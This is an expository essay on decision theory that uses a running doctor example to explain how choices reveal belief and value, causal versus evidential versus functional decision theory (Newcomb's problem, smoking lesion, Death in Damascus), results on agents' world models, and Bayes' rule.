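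Baccelli shows that the choices of an agent who departs from expected utility can reveal belief even without influence over the states. Several economists had concluded from Drèze's work that such influence was necessary. A cautious doctor might think only that the probability of infection is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, and judge each act by its expected utility at whichever probability in this range makes it look worst. She would use 0.1 to judge a bet on infection and 0.4 to judge a bet against it. Different acts again come with different probabilities, although she has no influence over the infection. The proof applies to her too, so her choices can reveal the whole range.

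Beliefs are hardest to recover in the classical case, where the agent assigns each event a single probability and can't affect which events occur. Baccelli does not treat the other result as a solution. The cautious doctor's range of probabilities may be wide because she dislikes uncertainty, not because of what she believes about infections, so we may again recover a mixture of belief and attitude. In an earlier paper, Baccelli argued that any complete solution needs preferences that choices do not reveal. For example, we might ask the doctor whether curing an infected patient matters more to her than sparing a healthy one the side effects. She can answer, even though no act lets her choose whether her patient is infected.

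### The freedom in Jeffrey's theory

In Jeffrey's theory, belief and value can mix even more thoroughly, because the same ranking can come from probabilities that depend on how desirable each proposition is. Let P and Des describe an agent's preferences, and choose four numbers a, b, c and d. For every proposition X, define

P′(X) = P(X) · (c · Des(X) + d)

Des′(X) = (a · Des(X) + b) / (c · Des(X) + d).

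The new pair describes the same preferences if three conditions hold. The quantity c · Des(X) + d must be positive for every proposition the agent ranks, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. It must equal 1 for the proposition that is true in every world, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. And ad − bc must be positive, because a negative value would reverse the ranking and zero would make all the propositions equally desirable.

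This works because probability, P, and probability times desirability, Q, both add up over incompatible propositions. The new probability is cQ + dP and the new product is aQ + bP. These weighted sums of P and Q also add up over incompatible propositions, so the new numbers obey Jeffrey's equation. We can also draw each proposition as an arrow in a plane, with P as its horizontal part and Q as its vertical part. The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, and joining incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows. The transformation turns and stretches the arrows but keeps them in the same order by slope.

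An example with three worlds can show the effect, although Bolker's theorem requires more. Suppose the worlds are equally likely and have utilities −1, 0 and 1, and let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1.

| Proposition | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst world | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |
| Worst or middle | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Middle world | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
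| Worst or best | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Middle or best | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Best world | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The order is the same in both columns of desirabilities, including the tie between the middle world and "worst or best". But in the new description, the agent thinks the best world is three times as likely as the worst. The agent now looks like an optimist who would be less pleased by success and more upset by failure.

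The transformation can also make facts look related when the agent considers them unrelated. In the earlier example, the doctor thought there was a 0.9 probability that she would treat the patient, whether or not the patient was infected. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.01 and d = 0.128. Her probability of infection becomes about 0.18 if she treats and 0.03 if she doesn't, so she seems to regard withholding the drug as strong evidence that the patient is healthy. Her ranking is unchanged, with treating at about 87.3 and not treating at about 86.2. We can reject this description if we know she thinks her decision has no bearing on whether the patient is already infected, but that knowledge would again have to come from somewhere other than her ranking.

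Preferences still put limits on belief. Suppose someone would rather hear that they are going to Rome than that they are going to Oslo, and would rather hear either than that they are staying at home. But they would rather hear "Oslo or home" than "Rome or home". Every assignment of probabilities and utilities that fits these preferences makes Oslo more probable than Rome. If Rome were at least as probable, "Rome or home" would offer a better trip with at least as good a chance, so they would prefer to hear that.

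The freedom also disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. When c is positive, a sufficiently bad proposition makes c · Des(X) + d negative, and when c is negative, a sufficiently good one does. So c must be 0, d must be 1, and the probabilities stay as they were. In Jeffrey's theory, then, whether an agent's beliefs are unique depends, oddly, on how extreme its values can be.

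### Probability as a degree of caring

If choices don't separate belief from value, probability may itself be a kind of value. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four accounts of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds. On the first, which is the usual account, only one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one. On the second, all the worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others and the weights measure how real they are. On the fourth, all the worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

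Wei Dai leans towards the last because of a problem with priors, the weights an agent has before observing anything. These should express total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights seems to contain some information. One proposal is to give more weight to worlds that a shorter program could produce, but which programs are short depends on the programming language, and an agent in total ignorance has no reason to favour one language over another. Arbitrary beliefs look like a defect, but it is less troubling if the weights express how much the agent cares about each world, since people are allowed to care about what they like.

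The doctor's calculations would not change. On this account, some worlds contain an infected patient and others a healthy one, and she gives the first group 0.2 of her concern. A positive test doesn't make her care less about the worlds where it was negative. But after a positive result, she can only help patients in worlds with that result, and infected patients make up a larger share of her concern there. She therefore acts as she would if she had updated her beliefs.

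According to Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed caring about worlds in proportion to how simple their mathematical laws are. Someone who does this will act much like a person with ordinary scientific expectations, because a world where the sun stops rising next June needs an extra clause in its laws and so gets less weight.

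An obvious objection, raised by a reader in the discussion of Wei Dai's essay, is that this permits wishful thinking. If no fact settles which world is real, people could care only about the worlds where everything goes well. The reply there was that people can't simply choose what they care about, just as they can't make themselves perfectly satisfied by deciding to value whatever happens. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real and you still wouldn't spend your savings on lottery tickets, then you already care about more than the worlds in which you win.

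This explains why most people don't think wishfully, but it doesn't show that wishful thinking is a mistake. Someone who sincerely cared only about the worlds where their ticket wins would be right to buy it. Most of us think this person is wrong about what will happen to the ticket. The same reader pointed out that wishing had never worked for him, and took this as evidence about the world he lives in. An account of probability ought to make sense of that inference, and a theory of caring can do so only by saying that he cares most about worlds whose future resembles their past.

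Matolcsi accepts that the weights express caring but objects to Garrabrant's choice of simplicity. He could just as well rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving the most dramatic a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. He suspects that simplicity appeals to people only because they have already seen physics succeed, in which case they have let evidence into what was meant to come before all evidence. He attaches only about 0.1 per cent of his concern to simplicity for its own sake. Yet he concludes that about 99 per cent of the influence of his decisions on what he cares about comes through mathematically simple worlds, because the world he sees looks so much like one of them. (He says that the numbers are "kind of made up".)

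To reach this conclusion, he has to judge how likely someone in a dramatic world would be to find that all objects fall at the same rate. That judgment is about what such a world would be like, and he isn't free to settle it by what he cares about. So caring could at most replace the weights he started with, and the probability of an observation given a world would remain a matter of belief.

Expecting something also feels different from caring about it. Matolcsi replies that anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, which is a bet that the time won't be wasted, and that being surprised means losing such a bet. This may capture the purpose of anticipation. But the example of the two doctors shows that people can make the same bets with different expectations, so a description of the doctors' bets leaves out something they could tell us about themselves. The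 example also shows that choices alone can't distinguish belief from caring, so it doesn't support the caring account either. Anyone who accepts other evidence can still hold that the doctors disagree about infections.

### What competent behaviour reveals

The doctors could hide their beliefs because nobody checked their choices against the facts. A different line of research studies what agents must know to do well at their tasks in the real environment.

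Richens and Everitt conclude in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that keeps making good decisions as its circumstances change must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. Their argument applies when the agent's decisions do not affect the circumstances being modelled and the best choice depends on those circumstances. In the argument, an observer who knows the agent's utility function gradually changes the circumstances and notes where the agent switches from one choice to another.

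Suppose a clinic sends the doctor patients, an unknown share r of whom are infected. We mix in patients we know are healthy, so that a share q come from the clinic, and she can't tell the two groups apart. A doctor who always makes the best choice will treat when qr, the share of all patients who are infected, is above 1/9. If she starts treating when q passes 5/9, then r must be (1/9) / (5/9) = 0.2. We can therefore learn the clinic's infection rate from her choices, without testing any patients.

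The calculation depends on knowing her utilities. If we wrongly thought she counted side effects as a loss of 20 instead of 10, we would expect her to switch at an infection rate of 2/9, and would conclude that r is 0.4. If she makes small errors, our estimate will also be slightly off. But Richens and Everitt note that the recovered model could be used to find good policies for any other objective defined on the same variables.

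*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) extends the idea to agents that pursue long sequences of goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted rate of failure.

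We can extract the model by offering the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose the doctor must press one of two buttons and then treat 100 infected patients. If she presses the green button, she succeeds if more than k of them recover. If she presses the red one, she succeeds if k or fewer do. We offer her this choice for every k from 0 to 100. A perfect doctor will press green up to k = 89 and red from k = 90 onward, because the drug cures 90 out of 100 patients on average. The k at which she switches to red, divided by 100, gives the probability of a cure.

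With n patients and a true cure rate of p, the estimate from an imperfect doctor is off by at most

√(2p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))).

This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random count can fall far from its average. At the switching point, each button must still have a reasonable chance of success, so that point can't be far from the average. With a δ of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.047 for 100 patients and about 0.005 for 10,000. Long goals therefore reveal a lot even about an agent that often fails. Richens and colleagues also show that agents concerned only with the next step can be optimal without such a model. A doctor who just has to pick the better of two drugs needs to know which one is better, but not how often either works.

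More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) deals with related theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

Richens and colleagues conclude from their result that a general agent must learn a world model, and that the agent's internal activity must encode this model because that activity determines what the agent does. This is a weak sense of "encode", since a table that listed the right button for every k would pass the test, much as the stored policy happened to satisfy Savage's axioms. We could work out the cure rate from the table even though the table has no separate entry for it. Researchers would have to examine an agent's internals to find out whether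 it stores the cure rate separately.

These results also don't solve the problem of the two doctors, because they assume we already know what the agent values. The observer sets the goal, and the agent counts as competent only if it achieves that goal in the actual environment. A doctor who wrongly believed that the drug cures 60 per cent of infections would switch to red at about k = 60. When k is 75 she would almost certainly fail, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. We could still infer her mistaken belief from where she switches, as long as we were sure that she wanted only to succeed. If success mattered more to her when many patients recovered, she would keep pressing green past k = 60, and we would mistake this for greater confidence in the drug.

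## What it means to believe that a choice affects the world

The doctor's belief that the drug cures nine infections in ten is a belief about what her choice would do. It enters the formula for an action's value through P(w | a), the probability of a world "given" the action. Decision theorists interpret this expression in three ways. The three interpretations give the same result in the doctor's case but lead to different choices in some other decisions.

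On the evidential reading, P(w | a) is ordinary conditional probability: the probability that w is actual and the agent does a, divided by the probability that she does a. It measures how confident she would be in w after learning that she does a. On the causal reading, P(w | a) is how likely w would be if she did a. On the functional reading, it is how likely w would be if a were the output of her decision procedure, meaning whatever turns her beliefs and goals into a choice.

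One event is often evidence of another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the second is more likely to land heads too, although the first has no effect on it. Similarly, if doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if it helps everyone who takes it. Someone who reads in the hospital records that a patient took the drug then has reason to think she is more likely to die, but no reason to withhold the drug.

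### States that specify what each action would do

Savage required states that the agent cannot influence, and the doctor's table met this condition because its states already specified whether the drug would cure an infection. The philosopher David Lewis called a state that specifies what every action would lead to a dependency hypothesis, because it describes how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. With two actions and two possible results for the patient, there are four:

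| State | Probability | Utility of treating | Utility of not treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well either way | 0.80 | 90 | 100 |
| Well only if treated | 0.18 | 90 | 0 |
| Ill either way | 0.02 | −10 | 0 |
| Well only if untreated | 0 | −10 | 100 |

With these probabilities, treating is again worth 88 and not treating 80.

The doctor can't change which row is true. If the second row describes her patient, the drug will make the patient well, but it will still be true that the patient would have been ill without it. The difference between the last two columns shows the doctor's influence. The fourth row describes a patient whom the drug would make ill. The doctor thinks this never happens, so she gives it a probability of 0.

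Even a perfect trial would not establish all four probabilities, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. It could show that 98 per cent of treated patients and 80 per cent of untreated patients end up well. But the figures would be the same if 78 per cent of patients were well either way, 20 per cent only if treated and 2 per cent only if untreated. The drug would then cure every infection but make one patient in fifty ill. Treating would still be worth 88 and not treating 80, because the value of each action depends only on how often it turns out well. The difference would matter to a doctor who minded causing an illness more than failing to cure one.

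### Versions of the causal theory

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. The answers are counterfactuals, such as "if I were to treat the patient, she would be well". Gibbard and Harper developed a suggestion that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis in 1972, which was to weight utilities by the probabilities of these conditionals:

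V(a) = Σ P(if I did a, o would result) · U(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o. The conditional about treatment is true in the first two rows of the doctor's table, so it has a probability of 0.98, and treating is again worth 88.

This formula assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* how the formula fails when there isn't. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each has a probability of 0, so the formula gives the bet a value of 0 and treats it as no worse than keeping your money.

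Lewis avoided this by letting dependency hypotheses specify chances. If the doctor thinks it is a matter of chance whether the drug cures a given infection, she needs only two hypotheses. The first, which has a probability of 0.8, is that the patient will be well whatever she does. The second, which has a probability of 0.2, is that the patient has a 0.9 chance of being well with treatment and none without it. The value of treating is the average of its values on the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and it is still 88. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reached the same formula by dividing the facts into those outside the agent's influence, such as the infection, and those within it, such as the recovery. He wanted to rely as little as possible on counterfactuals because people use them ambiguously.

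Another philosopher, James Joyce, uses a method called imaging. To suppose that the agent does a, we take the probability of each world in which she does something else and move it to the most similar worlds in which she does a. Ordinary conditional probability instead discards the worlds in which she does something else and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Gallow proves that these versions of causal decision theory all assign the same value to any given act if it is settled which outcome each act would lead to, given some assumptions about how outcomes are described and how the agent's beliefs follow the chances. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists differ "mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this too conciliatory and writing a paper to say so. But the versions give the same answer to Newcomb's problem,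 which made causal decision theory famous.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick published this problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A transparent box in front of you contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Her predictions are right 99 per cent of the time.

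| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose your utility is proportional to money. If you calculate expected value using conditional probabilities, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

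A causal theorist starts from the probability p that the million is already in the box. Your choice can't affect p. Taking only that box is therefore worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was.

Imaging shows where the two calculations differ. Suppose you think you are equally likely to make either choice. You then assign probability 0.495 to taking one box with the million there, 0.005 to taking one box without it, 0.005 to taking both with the million there, and 0.495 to taking both without it. To condition on taking one box, we discard the last two possibilities, and the probability of the million becomes 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. To image on taking one box, we keep the contents as they are in each possibility and change only the choice. The probability of the million is then 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5, so taking one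 box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually get $1,000,000, while people who take both usually get $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Even if the predictor is never wrong, someone who takes both boxes and gets $1,000 would have got nothing by taking only the opaque one, and someone who takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000 would have got $1,000 more by taking both.

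In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reply that it is circular to charge Newcomb's problem with rewarding irrationality. They agree that a predictor could reward a silly theory, such as always choosing the action that comes first in the alphabet, by paying only the people who follow it. But Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted action, however the person arrives at it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

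Causal theorists can accept much of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, but still irrational to take one box afterwards. One-boxers compare people who mostly found different amounts in the opaque box, while two-boxers compare two acts with the contents held fixed. They disagree about whether the first comparison is a reason to act once the box is sealed, so the fact that one-boxers usually end up richer doesn't settle the dispute.

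### Managing the news

The evidential theory looks worse when an act is evidence of something that did not depend on anyone's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow an imaginary world from Skyrms where smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000.

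Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers have the lesion and 10 per cent of non-smokers do. The conditional probability of avoiding cancer is then 0.108 for someone who smokes and 0.892 for someone who doesn't. Smoking has a conditional expectation of 109,000 and abstaining one of 892,000, so according to the evidential theory, one should abstain. But abstaining doesn't affect whether someone has the lesion, so they give up 1,000 only to get good news about it. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

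In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow quotes Jeffrey's view that there is no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as news, "for you make the news". You do make the news that you abstain, but you don't make the further news that you have no lesion.

The philosopher Ellery Eells offered a better defence. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. Once someone has taken her desire to smoke into account, smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer, so the evidential theory lets her smoke. By similar reasoning, it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this defence works only if the agent knows her own beliefs and desires and knows that she acts on them, and Lewis objected that some agents don't.

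Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a case that avoids the question of self-knowledge. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. She receives the letter. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, so the evidential theory recommends paying.

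Suppose that 1 per cent of houses have termites, and that 1,000 people would pay and 1,000 would refuse. Ten houses in each group have termites, and paying doesn't change that number. The 990 payers with sound houses receive the letter and lose $1,000 each, while the refusers with sound houses receive no letter. Among people who get the letter, paying is a reliable sign of a sound house, but the payers as a group end up $990,000 poorer than the refusers.

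### The output of a decision procedure

Evidential agents do better in Newcomb's problem and causal agents do better with the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a theory meant to do well in both. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function from beliefs and goals to an action. The agent asks what would follow if this function gave one output or another.

They explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will almost certainly show the same. Neither influences the other, but they match because both compute the same sum. Similarly, a reliable predictor has a model of the agent that computes roughly what the agent computes. If the agent's function had returned "take one box", the model would usually have returned it too. A lesion does no such computation, so the agent can hold it fixed when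 she imagines a different decision.

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's patient | treat | treat | treat |
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Termite letter | pay | refuse | refuse |

All three agents can have the same utility function. In Newcomb's problem, each may care only about getting more money. They can also agree that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and that choosing now does not cause what the predictor did yesterday. They differ only in how likely they think it is that the million is there if they take one box. This probability is 0.99 on the evidential and functional readings, and p on the causal one. So we can't conclude from someone's taking both boxes that she wants the million less than other people do.

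Yudkowsky and Soares support their distinction between predictors and lesions with a thought experiment about binding commitments. Before the prediction, a causal agent would gladly bind herself to take one box, because this would make the million more likely. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this would not affect her risk of cancer. The two problems therefore differ in a way that matters, but the causal theorist can explain the difference without a new theory, because the commitment to take one box comes early enough to cause the prediction.

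The functional theory also does not fully explain what it means to suppose that a function returned a different output. A function's output is fixed, so this is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a complete theory would need to account for such impossible suppositions and explain how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together. Suppose a predictor had no model of anyone's reasoning but had noticed that people from one town nearly always take one box. Her guesses might be just as accurate, but it is unclear whether they would depend on the agent's function or merely be correlated with it, as the lesion is.

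### Actions that shift the probabilities of states

Dependency hypotheses keep the probabilities of states fixed by making the states complicated. One can also keep the states simple and let their probabilities depend on the action. Drèze developed a theory of this kind for moral hazard, the insurers' term for cases where people's contracts change how much care they take.

Suppose a tennis player has a 0.6 chance of winning a match if she tries and a 0.1 chance if she doesn't, and that she cares only about a prize worth 100. A bet that pays the prize if she wins is worth 60 to her, because she would try, while one that pays it if she loses is worth 90, because she wouldn't. In Savage's theory the two values would have to add up to 100, since the same probability of winning applies to both bets. In Drèze's theory, the agent values each bet using whichever available probability makes that bet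 worth the most.

This influence can show in how much the player values learning early which bet she holds. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two bets she gets. If she sees the coin before the match, her prospects are worth (60 + 90) / 2 = 75. If she sees it only afterwards, they are worth 50, because she has a one-in-two chance of holding the winning bet however hard she tries. Someone who couldn't affect the match would value the two arrangements equally.

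Karni's expected utility theory without states of the world starts from actions, their effects and bets on those effects. The agent ranks combinations of an action and a bet, such as "treat, and win $10 if the patient is ill". If the ranking meets Karni's axioms, it determines a probability distribution over effects for each action. In the doctor's case, the probability of "well" is 0.98 with treatment and 0.80 without. She doesn't need an opinion about what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, which she couldn't learn from any trial.

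Making probabilities depend on actions does not settle what the dependence means. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* makes the same point about a representation theorem that Joyce proved in 1999, which yields either causal or evidential decision theory depending on how we interpret its probabilities.

### Probabilities for one's own choices

An evidential agent needs a probability for her own act to calculate a conditional probability as a ratio, and Jeffrey's equation treats acts like any other propositions. Isaac Levi thought this was a mistake. His slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction," means that someone still making up her mind can't also forecast what she will choose. Wolfgang Spohn likewise held that a decision model should contain no subjective probabilities for acts. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, points out that both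 men applied this only to the choice being made now and allowed probabilities for later choices. For example, you can be sure today that you won't decide to jump out of a window tomorrow.

Betting seems to support the ban. If we offer the doctor $10 if she treats her patient, she can win the money by treating, just as the tennis player can lose her match on purpose. Her willingness to bet may then reflect a plan she made because of the bet. Joyce replies that this only makes bets a poor way to measure her belief, like a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. The doctor may still have a degree of belief that she will treat. Joyce also argues that an agent who regards herself as free need not base this belief on her past behavior, because making a decision gives her new evidence about what she will do. Someone who has abandoned ten diets may be confident that she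 will keep to the eleventh once she has decided on it, though her friends may reasonably disagree.

Hájek also defends probabilities for one's own acts. Levi's ban on them is hard to limit to acts, because many other beliefs depend on what one will do. If the doctor has no probability for treating her patient, it is unclear how she could have one for the patient having side effects tonight or the hospital running out of the drug. It would be odd if she lost these opinions when she began to deliberate and recovered them when she finished.

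But comparing actions does not require these probabilities. In Bonanno's model, a possible world specifies the agent's environment, her action and the outcome. He requires only that the worlds she considers possible include at least one for each available action. She can then ask what she believes about the worlds in which she treats and those in which she does not, without judging which group is more probable. Joyce makes a related point about the causal theory, which replaces the ratio with the probability of what the act would bring about. So Levi and Spohn can keep the formula for V if they take P(w | a) as basic.

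In some decisions, the causal value of an option depends on how confident you are that you will choose it. In Gibbard and Harper's problem of Death in Damascus, which Soares and Levinstein adapt, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has perfectly predicted where you will be and has already decided to go there. You value your life at $1,000. If you are 90 per cent confident that you will stay, you should be 90 per cent confident that Death will be in Damascus. The causal value of staying is then 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and that of fleeing is 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as you become more confident that you will flee, you should also become more confident that Death will be in Aleppo.

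Joyce answers that you should keep revising these probabilities in light of the values they produce, until you are 50.05 per cent confident of staying and both acts are worth $499.50. Joyce then allows either act. Soares and Levinstein object that you die in either city, so you might as well save the dollar. An evidential theorist stays for that reason. A causal theorist who follows Joyce here relies on the probabilities that Levi wanted to exclude.

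The example also makes it harder to derive an agent's beliefs from her choices. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz argues that an agent's probabilities can change as she deliberates, so her final choice may not show which act had the higher causal expected utility when she began. Her choice also may not show which act she would rather learn that she will perform.

### What counts as an option

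We can't use any of these formulas until we know which actions to compare. The doctor can choose to give the drug, so her list should include that rather than "cure the infection." Curing the infection would be excellent if her patient had one, but it describes only the cases in which treatment works. It leaves out the risk of failure, so it would look better than it should.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that an option must leave open whatever the agent is unsure of. The example is a berry that might be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan. If it is in fact a blueberry, then eating it and eating a blueberry are the same act. But "I eat a blueberry" rules out poisoning, so its expected utility would be high even for someone almost certain that the berry was a tutsan.

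Schwarz suggests three conditions on a list of options. The agent must be able to make each option true through some decision. Every act she can perform must correspond to an option. And no option may entail another, so the list can't include both "raise a hand" and "raise the left hand". These conditions still allow descriptions that are too vague. Suppose you will get a reward for closing your eyes by accident and a punishment for closing them on purpose. "I close my eyes" may have a high expected utility, because if you close them, it will probably be by accident. But you can't decide to close them by accident, so choosing this option would get you the punishment.

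Another difficulty is that people can be wrong about what they are able to do. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, describes a man who hasn't noticed that his right arm is strapped down. He tries to raise it and is surprised when it doesn't move. If raising his arm was his best option, he failed to take it, but he hardly chose badly. Mullen concludes that options are usually decisions that the agent is certain she can make. Whether the arm then goes up is something she has beliefs about. When she doubts even her ability to decide, Mullen uses counterfactuals about what would happen if she made the decision.

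Schwarz considers similar proposals that treat the options as acts of trying, intending or deciding, but doesn't find them fully satisfactory. He instead adds propositions to the model, one for each decision the agent can make. These serve only as objects of choice and don't describe the decision or the movement that follows. The agent's beliefs must then connect each proposition with what she would do and what would result.

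## Bayes' rule: reasoning from observations back to worlds

A doctor usually learns something before she has to choose among her options. Suppose she orders a blood test that is positive for 90 per cent of infected patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones. These figures are likelihoods, P(o | w), the probability of an observation given a world. When the result arrives, she needs the posterior, P(w | o), the probability of a world given what she has observed.

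A complete world already includes the test result, so w here stands for either the group of worlds where the patient has an infection or the group where the patient doesn't. U(w, a) is the expected utility of action a within that group. As before, treating has utility 80 with an infection and 90 without one, while not treating has utility 0 with an infection and 100 without one.

### Reversing the arrow

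In a group of 1,000 patients like this one, 200 would have an infection and 800 would be healthy. The test would be positive for 180 of the infected patients and 160 of the healthy ones, so the probability of infection after a positive result is 180/340, or about 0.529. Of the 660 patients with negative results, 20 would be infected, so the probability of infection after a negative result is 20/660, or about 0.030.

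The general rule comes from calculating one quantity in two ways. The probability that w is true and the agent observes o is

P(w) · P(o | w) = P(o) · P(w | o).

Dividing by P(o) gives Bayes' rule:

P(w | o) = P(w) · P(o | w) / P(o).

Here P(o) is the sum of P(w) · P(o | w) over all worlds, which is 0.34 for a positive result. P(w) is the prior, the probability of world w before the observation.

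The likelihoods can't replace the prior, because they describe how often infected and healthy patients test positive, not how many patients are infected. At a clinic where only 2 per cent of patients are infected, 18 infected and 196 healthy patients in every 1,000 would test positive. The probability of infection after a positive result would then be 18/214, or about 0.084. This is below one ninth, the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so the doctor should not treat even after a positive result. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 at both clinics, but the doctor needs the prior odds to calculate the new ones.

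People often model the probability of observations given the world because it is easier to learn from limited data than the reverse. Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, work through a textbook example with records of the weather on 14 days and whether people played outside. They ask how likely people are to play on a sunny, cool, humid and windy day. None of the 14 days had that combination, so the probability can't be read directly from the records. But two of the nine days with play were sunny, three were cool, and so on. If the four features are independent once we know whether people played, multiplying these fractions gives the likelihood of the whole combination given play. Bayes' rule then gives a 0.205 probability that people play.

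Cho and Jacobs also state the rule in a form general enough to cover many kinds of probability. A channel assigns each element of one set a probability distribution over another set. The blood test is a channel from conditions to results. Given a prior, its Bayesian inversion is a channel from results back to conditions that satisfies the first equation above.

We can reverse a chain of channels one step at a time, starting from the end. Suppose the doctor sees only a clerk's record of the result, and the clerk writes down the wrong result one time in ten. She first reasons from the record to the result. A positive record has a probability of 0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.372, so the test was really positive with probability 0.306/0.372, or about 0.823. She then reasons from the result to the infection, which has a probability of 0.823 × 0.529 + 0.177 × 0.030, or about 0.441. If x is the true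 result, the calculation works because

P(w) · P(x | w) · P(o | x) = P(x) · P(w | x) · P(o | x) = P(o) · P(x | o) · P(w | x).

Each equality reverses one arrow, using the prior for the variable where that arrow starts. The chain holds only if the clerk's mistakes do not depend on whether the patient is infected.

The inversion isn't unique if some observation has probability 0. If the doctor was certain that the machine would never print "error" and it does, the equation reduces to 0 = 0 × P(w | o), and any posterior satisfies it. Cho and Jacobs show that two inversions can differ only on observations whose total probability is 0. On a continuous scale, every exact reading may have probability 0, so statisticians usually apply the rule to probability densities instead. For some unusual spaces, no inversion exists.

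### Choosing a policy one observation at a time

The doctor could wait for the test result, update her beliefs and choose the better action, or she could compare all four policies in advance and follow the best one. For her, both methods lead to the same choices.

If π is a policy and π(o) is the action it assigns to observation o, the value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(w) · P(o | w) · U(w, π(o)),

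where the sum runs over all worlds and observations. Replacing P(w) · P(o | w) with P(o) · P(w | o) and grouping the terms by observation gives

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · [ Σ_w P(w | o) · U(w, π(o)) ].

The expression in brackets is the expected utility of π(o) under the posterior. Each observation's term depends only on the action the policy assigns to that observation, so changing the action after a positive result, for example, leaves the term for a negative result unchanged. We can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, which means choosing the action with the highest posterior expected utility after each observation.

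The doctor's terms are:

| | Positive result (probability 0.34) | Negative result (probability 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 28.8 | 59.2 |
| Do not treat | 16.0 | 64.0 |

A policy's value is the sum of one number from each column. Treating only if the result is positive uses the larger number in each column and is worth 92.8. Always treating is worth 88, never treating is worth 80, and treating only if the result is negative is worth 75.2. If the doctor instead decides after seeing a positive result, she divides the numbers in the first column by 0.34. Treating is then worth about 84.7 and not treating about 47.1, so she still treats.

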